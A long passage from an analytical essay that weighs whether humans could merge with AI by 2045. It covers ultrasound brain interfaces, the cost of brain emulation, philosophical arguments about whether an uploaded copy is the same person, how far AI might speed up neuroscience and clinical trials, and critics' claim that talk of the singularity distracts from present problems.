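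The strongest result combines ultrasound with light. In *Photoacoustic imaging of human brain function through intact adult skulls*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) shone light into the heads of healthy adults. Blood absorbed the light and gave off ultrasound, which a dome of 3,072 sensors picked up. The researchers could tell apart the brain areas that controlled different movements, and the locations agreed with those from a powerful MRI scanner. The signal still came from blood, so the delay remains.

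### Molecules that report on neurons

Blood flow responds slowly to neural activity, so Merge hopes to use proteins that make the activity itself detectable by ultrasound. Mikhail Shapiro, another co-founder, developed the main candidates at the California Institute of Technology. These are gas-filled protein shells that some microbes use to float, and they reflect sound strongly. In 2023 his group described a version whose echo changes when it binds calcium. Calcium rushes into a neuron when the neuron fires, so such a protein could in principle reveal firing much sooner than blood flow does. The group tested it in living mice, but triggered the calcium signal with a drug and did not decode the animals' intentions.

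Neurons do not make these proteins naturally, so doctors would have to deliver the genes for them, probably with a modified virus. Core Memory reports that no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. The treatment would also be harder to undo than an implant, because a surgeon can take out a faulty electrode but nobody has a reliable way to remove a gene from billions of neurons. That makes it hard to justify for a healthy person who only wants faster access to a chatbot.

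Ultrasound can also write to the brain, because focused waves change how neurons fire. *Sonogenetics Offers Promise to Startup Neurotech Firms* (Rice, 2025) describes a method that adds genes to chosen cells so they respond to the waves. Zhang found no system, in animals or people, that both reads blood flow by ultrasound and writes to the brain. He also discusses a study by Brna and colleagues, who found dying neurons in four squirrel monkeys after repeated sessions of up to 90 minutes, even though the pulses were within the usual safety limits. Imaging exposes the brain to far less ultrasound, so the finding raises concern mainly about writing.

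### First tests in people

Merge says it plans to "think in decades rather than years", and gave no date for clinical trials at its launch in January 2026 (TechInformed, *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman*). Its first device may sit on the dura, the membrane around the brain, which would mean opening the skull. A rival, Bridge Neurotech, is trying to read brain activity through the skull from the start. In October it was enrolling healthy adults for its first study, in which they do simple tasks while the device measures their brain activity (Constantin, 2026, *‘The pieces are finally in place’*).

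MIT News reported in November 2025 that the circulatronics team hoped to begin clinical trials of a treatment for disease within three years. Getting from a first trial to approval can take decades. BrainGate's first participant received an electrode implant in 2004, and the FDA has still not approved any such implant for paralysis. If circulatronics trials began in 2028 and approval took as long, the treatment would still be unapproved in 2050.

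| Requirement | Best evidence so far | Step still missing in people |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Simple 10-micrometre discs, made in bulk on silicon wafers | A device that can also sense and transmit, small enough for a capillary |
| Travel through the blood | Discs on white blood cells in mice; millimetre-sized magnetic capsules in pigs | A first injection of electronics that lodge in the brain |
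| Cross the blood-brain barrier | Discs on white blood cells in mice, only where the brain was inflamed | Crossing into healthy brain tissue |
| Find the right cells | About 14,000 discs at one inflamed spot in mice | Reaching chosen cells in a healthy cortex |
| Sense neurons | A 0.3-millimetre sensor in mouse cortex, placed by surgery | Any recording from a free-floating device that the bloodstream itself carried to the brain, which nobody has achieved in animals either |
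| Stimulate neurons | Light-powered discs in mice | A safety trial in patients |
| Receive power | Light through a mouse's skull and brain; ultrasound to a rat's leg nerve | Enough power through a human skull without overheating the brain |
| Send data out | Light from a mouse's cortex; echoes from a rat's leg nerve | Separate signals from very many devices at once |
| Do no harm | Six months in mice | Years of follow-up |
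| Read through the skull without implants | Blood signals during movement in healthy adults | Control of a computer in real time |
| Make neurons visible to ultrasound | Calcium-sensing proteins in mice | A gene therapy that reaches most of an adult's brain |

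## Copying a brain, and whether the copy is the person

Nobody has built the nanobots that Kurzweil expects to scan brains from inside the capillaries. Researchers who hope to emulate brains instead slice them after death, and have made the most progress with worms and flies. Even if a human brain were copied perfectly, it would still be unclear whether the person had survived or the copy was a new person with the same memories.

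Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe the work, which has three steps.

1. **Record.** Researchers measure the activity of neurons in a living animal. After its death they cut the brain into sections tens of nanometres thick, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace every neuron and connection. The resulting wiring diagram is a connectome.
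2. **Model.** They write equations for each neuron and adjust them until the model's activity matches the recordings.
3. **Run.** They connect the model to a real or simulated body and compare what it does with the original animal.

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model of a brain an "emulation" only if it behaves like the brain for the same internal reasons. They call a model that only gives the right outputs a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which can imitate the writer's style but will probably make up an answer when asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. By this standard, the program that Kurzweil built from his late father's writings is a simulation.

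### From the worm to the mouse

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. Its wiring diagram took 15 years to make and came out in 1986, but nobody has yet emulated the animal. One of the best models, BAAIWorm (2024), includes 136 of the neurons and reproduces one behaviour, a zigzag crawl towards a chemical. Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict brain activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. At that rate, predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

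The fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, and researchers have finished wiring diagrams of a female brain and of a male brain and nerve cord. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the female one to build a model that, according to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), has 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Each model neuron follows a simple rule,

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I,

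where V is its voltage, V₀ the resting voltage, I the input from other neurons and τ the time over which a disturbance fades. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Despite this simplicity, the model correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a virtual body. The company claimed that this had produced several behaviours for the first time, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. *The Verge* responded with the headline "No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer", cited in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026). Eon's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest and calls the fly "still very much a work-in-progress".

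Later work examines how much behavior a fly's wiring can produce. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports that the wiring can turn sensation into movement without training. *The cyborg fly* (2026) finds that reflexes survive when engineered actuators move the body, but coordination needs stand-ins. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons running on one chip, so computing power is not the obstacle.

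| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Neurons recorded at once | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Complete, from about ten animals | About half | One or two behaviours |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% | Eye movements, and swimming in response to moving scenery |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands | Feeding, grooming and some movement |
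| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain | About 1% | Cortex with mostly estimated wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | A tiny fraction, in patients | Tests of scale with simplified neurons |

Researchers have built models of larger brains without complete maps of their wiring. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) describes a supercomputer simulation of the mouse cortex, although nobody has traced the wiring of a whole mouse cortex. Engineers have also run models approaching the size of a human brain, but the wiring in these models comes from general rules, so they are not copies of any person's brain.

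### Why the wiring diagram is not enough

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but electron microscopy misses most of the molecules that determine how strong each connection is and how easily each neuron fires. It also often misses gap junctions, the points where current passes directly from one neuron to another.

In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in worms one at a time and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they do not touch. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that can act in this way, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm model that included them.

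An animal's behavior also depends on its state. A worm searches when its food disappears and rests after a large meal, using the same neurons and much the same connections. But two worms of the same age can differ in 40 to 50% of their connections, although worms behave much alike. Some details of the wiring must therefore matter little, but nobody knows which. Anyone copying a person would need to know, because the copy would have to preserve the details that distinguish that person from others.

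*Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* is more hopeful and argues that the fly results show that wiring alone is a strong constraint. That is fair for feeding and grooming, which vary little from fly to fly. But a virtual animal can mislead. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the connectome into the controller of a virtual fly. If a computer tunes such a controller until the body walks well, the walking does not show that a real fly's brain works the same way.

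Reading a memory from a preserved brain would be much better evidence that brain maps can capture a person. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, helps run a campaign that offers a $100,000 grand prize, not yet won, for the first true demonstration.

### What a mouse or a human would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. These figures are probably too low, because a mouse has about nine times as much brain tissue per neuron as a zebrafish larva. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of around $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the mapping of a human brain within the paper's suggested budget of $100 billion.

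In 2023, the research charity Wellcome estimated the cost and time of mapping a mouse brain. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, 20 electron microscopes would have to run for about five years. Imaging would cost $200 to $300 million, and paying people to correct the computer's tracing would add $7 to $21 billion. Newer AI tools have brought the correction cost down to roughly that of imaging.

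A human brain would produce 2,000 to 2,800 times as much image data as a mouse brain. Imaging it with the same 20 microscopes would take at least 10,000 years, and finishing in five years would require at least 40,000 microscopes. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary light can show finer detail, has imaged whole mouse brains far faster, but not yet sharply enough to trace every connection.

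Running the copy would be easier than making it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron would take 300,000 to 4 million calculations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed the same, a whole brain would take between 2.6 × 10¹⁶ and 3.4 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second, which lies between Kurzweil's two estimates from 2005. It would fill the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest AI chips of 2025, a small number for a modern data centre.

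The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that full emulations of the fly and the zebrafish are three to eight years away. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) predicts a coarse-grained model of a mouse brain within five years and a model based on a primate connectome in about ten. Kurzweil expects a particular human mind to be uploaded in about 2040, which would leave only about four years to get from the primate model to a faithful copy of one person. That looks very unlikely unless the work speeds up a great deal.

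### A pattern in a stream

Today's methods of mapping a brain destroy it, so anyone who used them to upload themselves would need to know whether the copy would be them. In *Who am I?*, Kurzweil (2002) compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which lasts even though the water constantly changes. *This is your brain on neural implants* (Kurzweil, 2012) develops the idea into an argument for gradual replacement with four premises.

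1. The body continually replaces its matter, and the person survives.
2. Only a pattern lasts through these changes, so the person is the pattern.
3. Replacing a small part of the brain with an artificial part that keeps the pattern leaves the same person.
4. A long series of such replacements also leaves the same person.

He concludes that someone whose whole brain had become artificial in this way would still be the same person.

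The first premise is slightly overstated, since the DNA in a neuron can last a lifetime. The second is much weaker. A wooden ship stays the same ship while its crew replaces the planks over fifty years, but it may be a physical object that survives the gradual replacement of its parts rather than a pattern. The same may be true of a person.

Kurzweil himself describes the hardest case for his view that a person is a pattern. In it, technicians scan someone's brain during the night and build a duplicate, "You 2", with all of that person's memories. In the morning they offer to dispose of the old body. The sleeper would refuse, and Kurzweil agrees that "You 2 is not you." But You 2 has the same pattern, so having the same pattern cannot be enough to make it the same person.

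He also saw that gradual replacement ends with the same kind of artificial brain as You 2. In 2002 he inferred that gradual replacement would also be "the end of me", and left the puzzle unsolved. By 2012 he had decided that gradual replacement preserves the person and scanning does not, although he still called the results "entirely equivalent". These views are consistent only if a person's identity depends on how the new brain came about as well as on its pattern.

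### When the original is still alive

In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a similar case, in which a machine scans a traveller on Earth, destroys his body and builds an exact replica on Mars. The replica even has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Many people would call this a fast way to travel. Then a new scanner leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart, so that he has only days to live. He talks by video to his replica, who promises to care for his family and finish his book.

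Parfit points out that "the same" can mean either exactly alike or one and the same thing. Two white billiard balls may be exactly alike and still be two balls. The replica is exactly like the traveller but will live for decades after the traveller dies.

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), David Chalmers presents an argument against uploading. He imagines that a computer copies the brain of a man named Dave without harming him. The digital copy is not Dave, because Dave is still there. It is hard to see how destroying the original could turn the copy into Dave, so uploading that destroys the brain would kill him.

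One reply is that Dave is whoever continues him most closely, so the copy becomes Dave only if the original no longer exists. This makes survival depend on what happens to someone else. If a technician forgot to destroy the original, the copy would not be Dave, even though the copy itself would be exactly the same.

Parfit replies that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, an unbroken chain of memories, intentions and character, even if the person at the end is not strictly the same one. On this view, being destroyed and replicated is "about as good as ordinary survival". Parfit (1987) applies the same judgement to the dying traveller. Few people in the traveller's position would find this comforting, but that may be a fact about human feelings rather than about survival.

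Asking the people involved does not settle the question either. Carboncopies notes that the upload would be just as convinced of being the original as the biological person, and objects to the habit of letting the biological person's word decide. The objection is fair, but it leaves two equally sincere claims. Philosophers are also divided. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teletransportation, and 31% the view that the person dies.

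### One per cent a month

Chalmers thinks gradual uploading is much safer. Suppose a surgeon replaces 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work exactly as the old tissue did. If Daveₙ is the man after n months, then

Dave₁ = Dave₀, Dave₂ = Dave₁, …, Dave₁₀₀ = Dave₉₉,

and so Dave₁₀₀ = Dave₀. To reject the conclusion, a critic has to say that one of these small steps ends Dave's life. Chalmers adds that the steps could be as small as a single neuron.

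A critic can answer that many small steps sometimes add up to a large one, as when removing single grains of sand eventually leaves no heap. Dave might survive each month almost completely and still be gone after 100 months. Chalmers replies that, by that reasoning, the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain would be slowly killing everyone too.

The argument also depends on Dave staying conscious. Chalmers considers two ways Dave could lose consciousness. It might vanish when a single neuron was replaced, which seems extremely unlikely. Or it might fade slowly while Dave went on insisting that he saw and felt as much as before, which would make him badly wrong about his own experience. Chalmers concludes that consciousness would probably remain. Philosophers who think consciousness depends on biology would accept one of these odd outcomes instead. An experiment could not easily refute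 them, because with perfect artificial neurons Dave would say the same things whether or not he stayed conscious.

Chalmers asks why, if a person can survive gradual replacement over months, they could not survive it over hours, seconds or all at once. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, answers that speed matters even for ordinary objects. A car stays the same car if its parts are replaced over years, but not if a garage replaces them all overnight. Weber explains the difference by how much of an object's next state comes from parts that already belong to it.

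He illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part needs three units of time to become an established one. If r parts change in each unit, the number of established parts is

100 − 3r.

That gives 97 established parts at a rate of one, 85 at five and 70 at ten. If all 100 change at once, none are established. A scanned copy has no established parts either, because its parts never worked in the old brain. Weber admits that nobody can say exactly how much continuity is enough. Still, his account gives Kurzweil the distinction he needs between gradual replacement and copying, but Kurzweil would have to give up the claim that a person is only a pattern.

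### Schneider's case against merging

Susan Schneider argues in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019) that people who enhance their brains may end their lives without knowing it. She gives three reasons. If microchips cannot be conscious, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness would leave a being that acts like a person but feels nothing. If a person is a pattern, two copies would both be that person, which she thinks is impossible. Finally, too many changes might replace the person with someone else.

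The first possibility remains open, though Chalmers's argument counts against it. To deal with the second, Schneider suggests that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. A scanned copy fails this test because it starts somewhere else. A brain whose neurons are replaced in place can pass, as can a living brain linked to a computer. The objection therefore applies much more to uploading than to Kurzweil's main prediction.

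Her third reason bears directly on that prediction. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider describes someone who adds a chip for memory, then one for the internet, and keeps adding more. "At what point will you even be you?" she asks. Chalmers would answer that the person survives if each stage is continuous enough with the one before. People already change greatly between childhood and old age.

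But they have decades to do it. A millionfold expansion takes about 20 doublings, so completing it between 2035 and 2045 would require one every six months. After ten doublings, the biological brain would supply about a thousandth of the total computing power. Someone who identifies the person with the brain could say the person was still there, as a very small part of something else. Kurzweil identifies the person with a slowly changing pattern, and anyone who shares that view should be more worried by such rapid change.

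### A merger that preserves nobody

The table compares how the main views treat each procedure. The psychological view is the one that ties survival to memories and character.

| Procedure | Person as living brain | Psychological view | Kurzweil in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking a living brain to a computer | Survives | Survives unless the mind changes too much or too fast | Survives |
| Replacing neurons one by one | Probably dies, unless the artificial brain counts as the same brain | Survives | Survives |
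| Copying a brain that stays alive | Only the original is the person | Disputed | Only the original is the person |
| Copying a brain and destroying it | Dies | Survives, on many versions | Dies, if You 2 is not the person |

Kurzweil's prediction could come true whether or not a copy of a brain is the same person as the original. Researchers could check the prediction by testing what the merged beings can do, but the results would be the same whether the original people had survived or replicas had replaced them. A merger could therefore happen in 2045 without any of the original people surviving.

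Identity matters more to the reasons for wanting a merger. The question hardly arises for implants that read from the brain or send it simple signals, because the person stays in place, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to avoid death. Kurzweil expects people to keep a backup in case of a fatal accident, but by his own reasoning the restored backup would be You 2, a different person, and the original would already be dead. Identity also matters to Musk's hope of keeping people in charge of AI, since successors with human memories might not be the people he wanted to protect.

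Chalmers expects that once friends and relatives have gone through gradual uploading and seem unchanged, doubts about their survival will look "faintly ridiculous". He may be right about what people will believe, but Kurzweil says that friends would be just as content with You 2, so friends' confidence would be poor evidence that the person had survived.

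## Whether AI could shorten the remaining work

At the past rate of progress, engineers would need about 70 more years to build an implant with as many channels as the optic nerve has fibres. The best argument for a merger by 2045 is that human researchers set this rate, and AI at or above human level could do decades of neuroscience and engineering in a few years. The argument has four premises.

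1. AI will match or surpass the best human scientists by about 2030.
2. Millions of copies will be able to study the brain at once, each working faster than a person.
3. Brain research is slow mainly because good ideas and skilled people are scarce.
4. Human trials will be short enough, or simulations good enough, for a new device to reach users within a few years of its invention.

If all four claims are true, a merger could arrive by 2045 even though today's devices are far from achieving one. AI's recent progress makes the predicted date for AI scientists plausible, so most of the doubt is about research and testing.

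### Amodei's version and Kurzweil's

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He argues that biology has about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. He thinks more talent could make them ten times as frequent. Amodei calls the result the "compressed 21st century" and expects the same speed-up in neuroscience.

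His evidence is that the same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists found CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Neither point is conclusive. Successful scientists also attract the most money and the best students, which helps them succeed again. CRISPR looks like an obvious lead only in hindsight. Biologists overlooked many other leads too, and it takes experiments to find out which are worthless.

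Amodei does not expect a hundredfold speed-up, because experiments take time and some depend on the results of earlier ones. He also thinks mind uploading will probably take longer than the 5 to 10 years he considers.

Kurzweil relies more on simulation. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan*, Kurzweil (2024) predicted that by the end of the 2020s biological simulators would produce some of the key evidence on safety and effectiveness in hours instead of years. The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* quotes him as saying that trials on "simulated humans" will be happening by 2030. He concedes that a simulation might miss a danger, but points out that it could cover far more patients, with more combinations of illnesses, than a real trial. In *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, Gefen (2026) reports that scientists were intrigued by his related claim about ageing but far from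 convinced.

Kurzweil was writing mainly about medicines. A simulator would need something close to a working copy of a human brain to predict how years with artificial neurons would affect someone's thinking, and nobody has yet emulated even a worm's brain.

### What AI did in 2026

On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which far surpassed him in the final stages, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

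The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that other people confirmed the proof within a day. Dozens of them compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs checked the logic. Alpöge himself does not yet understand all the arguments. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, now use Lean to claim a theorem before they write it up in readable form. Computers can do all of this checking without waiting for cells to grow or patients to heal.

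Computers can also check much of the work AI does on AI. Researchers can run new code in seconds and compare two training methods by testing the models they produce. Jack Clark wrote in May that Claude produced most of Anthropic's code, and that in one experiment a single person directed nine AI research agents. He expects AI systems to design their own successors by December 2028. Anthropic's results support the premises about AI's ability and numbers, but they provide little evidence about how fast AI can study living tissue.

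Brain mapping combines computer work with slow physical work. For a mouse brain, AI has cut the cost of correcting the computer's tracing to about that of imaging, which makes the whole map more than ten times cheaper. Researchers can check the AI's tracing against samples that experts traced by hand. But imaging the brain would still take 20 microscopes about five years, and even if tracing were free, the remaining cost would fall only by half.

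Neural decoding depends on data from living people. Neuralink can test a new decoder on its 50,000 hours of stored recordings without a new experiment, but only people with implants can supply more. The first participant alone has supplied more than 9,000 hours, according to The News International. In 2026, people with paralysis also controlled a digital avatar's speech and gestures at the same time. C5N's *Aseguran que la fusión entre el cerebro humano y la inteligencia artificial* describes this work and adds that today's devices assist patients and do not make healthy people more intelligent.

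### Work that has to happen in living bodies

Investor.bg's *Neuralink получи зелена светлина да имплантира чипа си във втори пациент* reports that most of the electrode threads in Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first human patient, came loose within a month, and that he said his brain had moved inside his skull up to three times as much as the company expected. A more intelligent designer might have allowed for more movement, but would still have had to test the threads in a living person.

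The same case shows how quickly engineers can correct a fault that appears early. Before the second operation, Neuralink proposed placing threads 8 millimetres deep instead of 3 to 5, and the FDA agreed. A fault that takes ten years to appear would delay the work much more.

Animal tests also limit how much time AI could save. AI could reduce the number of bad designs that are tested on animals, but researchers would still have to leave an electrode in a monkey for a year to find out whether it works that long. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) cites reports that about 1,500 animals have died in Neuralink's experiments since 2018, including some 280 sheep, pigs and monkeys. Human patients also need screening, brain scans, an operation under general anaesthetic and time for the tissue to heal.

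AI may do more to improve a trial's chance of success than to shorten it. *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, a reply to Amodei from Asimov Press, makes this distinction. About 90% of the drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 50%, a company would need an average of two candidates, instead of ten, to get one success. The successful trial could still take as long as before.

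Recruiting patients is also slow. More than 1,000 people had signed up for Neuralink's first study by the spring of 2024, but fewer than 100 qualified. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Brochure* (2023) asked for people with little or no use of all four limbs who had a reliable caregiver. They also had to commit to at least two hours of research sessions a week for about six years.

Healthy volunteers should be easier to find, since even one American adult in a thousand would be more than 250,000 people, but operating on them is harder to justify. An implant may let a paralysed person type or speak again, which can be worth the risk of bleeding or infection. A healthy person can already do both at least as fast as implant users, so the device would have to offer something that a phone cannot.

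Subsense, the company that Kurzweil advises, hopes to avoid surgery. Users would inhale nanoparticles, and a cap containing magnetic coils would control them inside the brain. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that the company is still experimenting on mice and that the technology is years away. Even without surgery, researchers would have to find out what the particles do to a brain over many years.

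### A timetable to 2045

Neuralink's history indicates how long the early stages realistically take. Musk founded the company in 2016, and the FDA allowed human tests in May 2023. The first operation followed in January 2024, according to Expansión's *Neuralink obtiene el aval de la FDA y avanza hacia la comercialización* (2026), and the FDA cleared the LINK trial in November 2026. Design and animal testing therefore took about seven years, and the first human tests about three.

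LINK will follow its participants for 24 months, according to AiSeek. Such a trial would take about four years, including a year for recruitment and surgery and another for analysis and the regulator's review. Healthy people would probably need a longer follow-up. The longest follow-up in the registry entry for Neuralink's first study, which Syfrah reproduces, is 72 months. A trial that followed healthy people for that long would take eight years, including the same two extra years. Allowing five more years for the device to spread is a guess, and an optimistic one if the device requires brain surgery.

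These stages add up to 20 years from the first human test to wide use. If a device that could extend the cortex were ready for human testing on January 1, 2027, it would come into wide use in 2047. AI therefore cannot meet the 2045 date by speeding up invention alone.

No such device exists, so the table also includes the research needed to reach a million channels, roughly the number of fibres in one optic nerve.

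| Stage | Past pace | Research, design and animal tests ten times faster | Needed for 2045, with full follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 70 years | 7 years | 7.2 years |
| Design and animal tests | 7 years | 8 months | 9 months |
| First human tests | 3 years | 3 years | 14 months |
| Trial in patients | 4 years | 4 years | 26 months |
| Trial in healthy people | 8 years | 8 years | 74 months |
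| Spread to wide use | 5 years | 5 years | 6 months |
| Total, starting in 2027 | 97 years, to 2124 | 28 years, to 2054 | 18 years, to the start of 2045 |

The last column keeps 12 months of observation in the first human tests, 24 in the trial of patients and 72 in the trial of healthy people. That is nine years of waiting, which leaves nine years for the other 88 years of work:

88 / 9 ≈ 9.8.

The required speed-up is almost exactly Amodei's factor of ten. Amodei applies that factor to discoveries, but here it would also have to apply to recruitment, surgery, regulatory review and sales. Recruitment, operations and review would together have to take about two and a half months in each of the two later trials, instead of two years. The device would then have to spread widely within six months of approval.

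If every stage were sped up equally, each would need to run only 5.4 times as fast, but the trial in patients would then last nine months, less than half its follow-up period.

Several of these assumptions favour an early date. The tenfold speed-up begins at once, and every design works the first time. A million channels is also a modest target, since reaching one channel per neuron would take 170 years at the past pace, or 17 years at ten times that, and human tests would come afterwards. On the other hand, companies could run some stages in parallel, and a merger could begin with a few thousand early users, before the technology was widely used.

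### Simulations and new rules

Regulators could save more time by accepting shorter trials than AI could save. The registry entry for Neuralink's first study already lists safety at 12 months as the main result and harm up to 72 months as a secondary one. Another entry, which Syfrah reproduces, does the same but tracks harm only up to 48 months. If regulators approved devices on 12 months of data and kept watching for harm afterwards, the trials in patients and in healthy people would take three years each. If research, design and animal tests also went ten times faster, the first healthy customers could have the device in late 2043, and wide use would follow in 2048. But thousands of healthy people might then have an implant before anyone knew its effects on the brain over ten years.

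Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new treatments barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a benefit. Regulators cleared the COVID-19 vaccines in nine months, and he thinks about two months would have been enough. He considers his forecast compatible with a typical drug taking about a year from start to finish. He is right about proving a benefit, since researchers don't need a thousand patients to detect an effect as large as someone becoming able to speak.

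Proving safety is different. If none of n people suffers a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as about

3 / n,

at the usual 95% level of confidence. After 30 people without serious harm, the risk could still be 10%. To show that it is below one in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 people, and they would have to follow them for long enough to detect slow damage.

Better simulation could reduce the number of people and animals needed for testing. FoundMyFitness' *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan*, an interview with the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, suggests that detailed models of a person's biology could cut trials from years to months or even weeks, but that laboratory validation would still be necessary. According to Asimov Press, AI needs rich human data, especially from small early studies, before it can propose good drug candidates.

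For implants, simulation is likely to help first with physical questions, such as how a thread bends as the brain moves or how much an implant heats the tissue, because engineers understand the physics and can measure the results. Simulation could therefore replace some animal tests well before it could replace years of follow-up in healthy people.

### Signs that the argument is working

A rapid rise in the number of working channels in human implants would suggest that AI can speed up work on the brain, which more proofs in mathematics would not show. A tenfold speed-up would cut the historical doubling time from seven years to about eight months. At that rate, if Neuralink puts its planned 3,000-channel implant into a person in 2027, an implant in 2029 should have about 20,000 working channels. A figure nearer 6,000 would mean that the company was still doubling its channel count about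 every two years, as it would have between 2024 and 2027.

Kurzweil's version needs a different test, in which a company publishes a simulator's predictions before the operations. These could include how many electrodes will still work in each participant after two years and what harm the implant will cause. If the predictions proved accurate for several designs, regulators would have a reason to shorten the follow-up for the next design. LINK could provide an early test, but even participants who have their operations in 2027 will not complete 24 months of follow-up until 2029.

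## The argument that the prospect distracts from present problems

The participants in Neuralink's LINK trial will live with electrodes in their brains for years before anyone knows whether a merger by 2045 is realistic. They will need doctors who can treat complications and a company that keeps the device working. The distraction claim made by critics of the singularity is that attention to a distant or speculative prospect reduces the attention or resources given to present problems such as these.

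Critics apply the claim of distraction to public concern, to money and expert time, to law, and to ethics. It can be true of one without being true of the others. Newspaper readers may worry about superintelligent machines without affecting research funding, and lawmakers may pass a bad law that the public never hears about. Critics also mean different prospects. Some object to the hope of merging with machines, while most of those writing since 2023 object to the fear that AI will cause a catastrophe.

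### Public concern

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett told the *Financial Times* in 2017 that "the whole singularity stuff" was preposterous and "distracts us from much more pressing problems". He worried that people would come to depend on AI tools and give them more authority than they deserve.

1. People can worry about only so many things at once.
2. Talk of the singularity makes them worry about superintelligent machines.
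3. This worry replaces some of their concern about the AI tools they already use.
4. Therefore, talk of the singularity leaves people less concerned about a present problem.

Critics sometimes quote Barack Obama in support of this argument. He told *Wired* in 2016 that most people were not spending much time worrying about the singularity, but were worrying about whether a machine would take their job. His remark counts against the second premise, because if few people think about the singularity, it cannot be taking much attention away from other problems.

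The third premise is also doubtful, because concern about one risk need not reduce concern about another. Someone who hears that AI might one day escape human control may become more suspicious of the program that screens job applications. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that a risk this large has many possible causes, and that thinking about them can also draw attention to smaller dangers.

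Dennett's worry applies more to people who hope to merge with AI than to people who fear it. Someone afraid of handing control to a superintelligence has a reason to be careful with a chatbot, but someone who looks forward to merging with AI may see growing dependence on it as progress, as Altman did when he wrote that the merge had already begun.

### Money and expert time

A grant or a year of a scientist's career can be spent only once, so the prospect of a singularity could more plausibly divert research funding and time from present problems than divert public concern from them.

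1. Money and skilled people are limited.
2. The prospect of superhuman AI, or of merging with it, attracts a large share of both.
3. Without that prospect, much of this share would go to present problems.
4. Therefore, the prospect leaves present problems with less.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a historical version of this argument in a 2024 paper on what they call the TESCREAL ideologies (transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism). They argue that these movements share members and ideas, descend partly from twentieth-century eugenics, and drive the race to build AGI. In their view, the race harms marginalized people and concentrates power, while talk of safety and of benefiting humanity helps its leaders avoid blame. They want engineers to build systems with defined tasks instead,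 because such systems can be properly tested.

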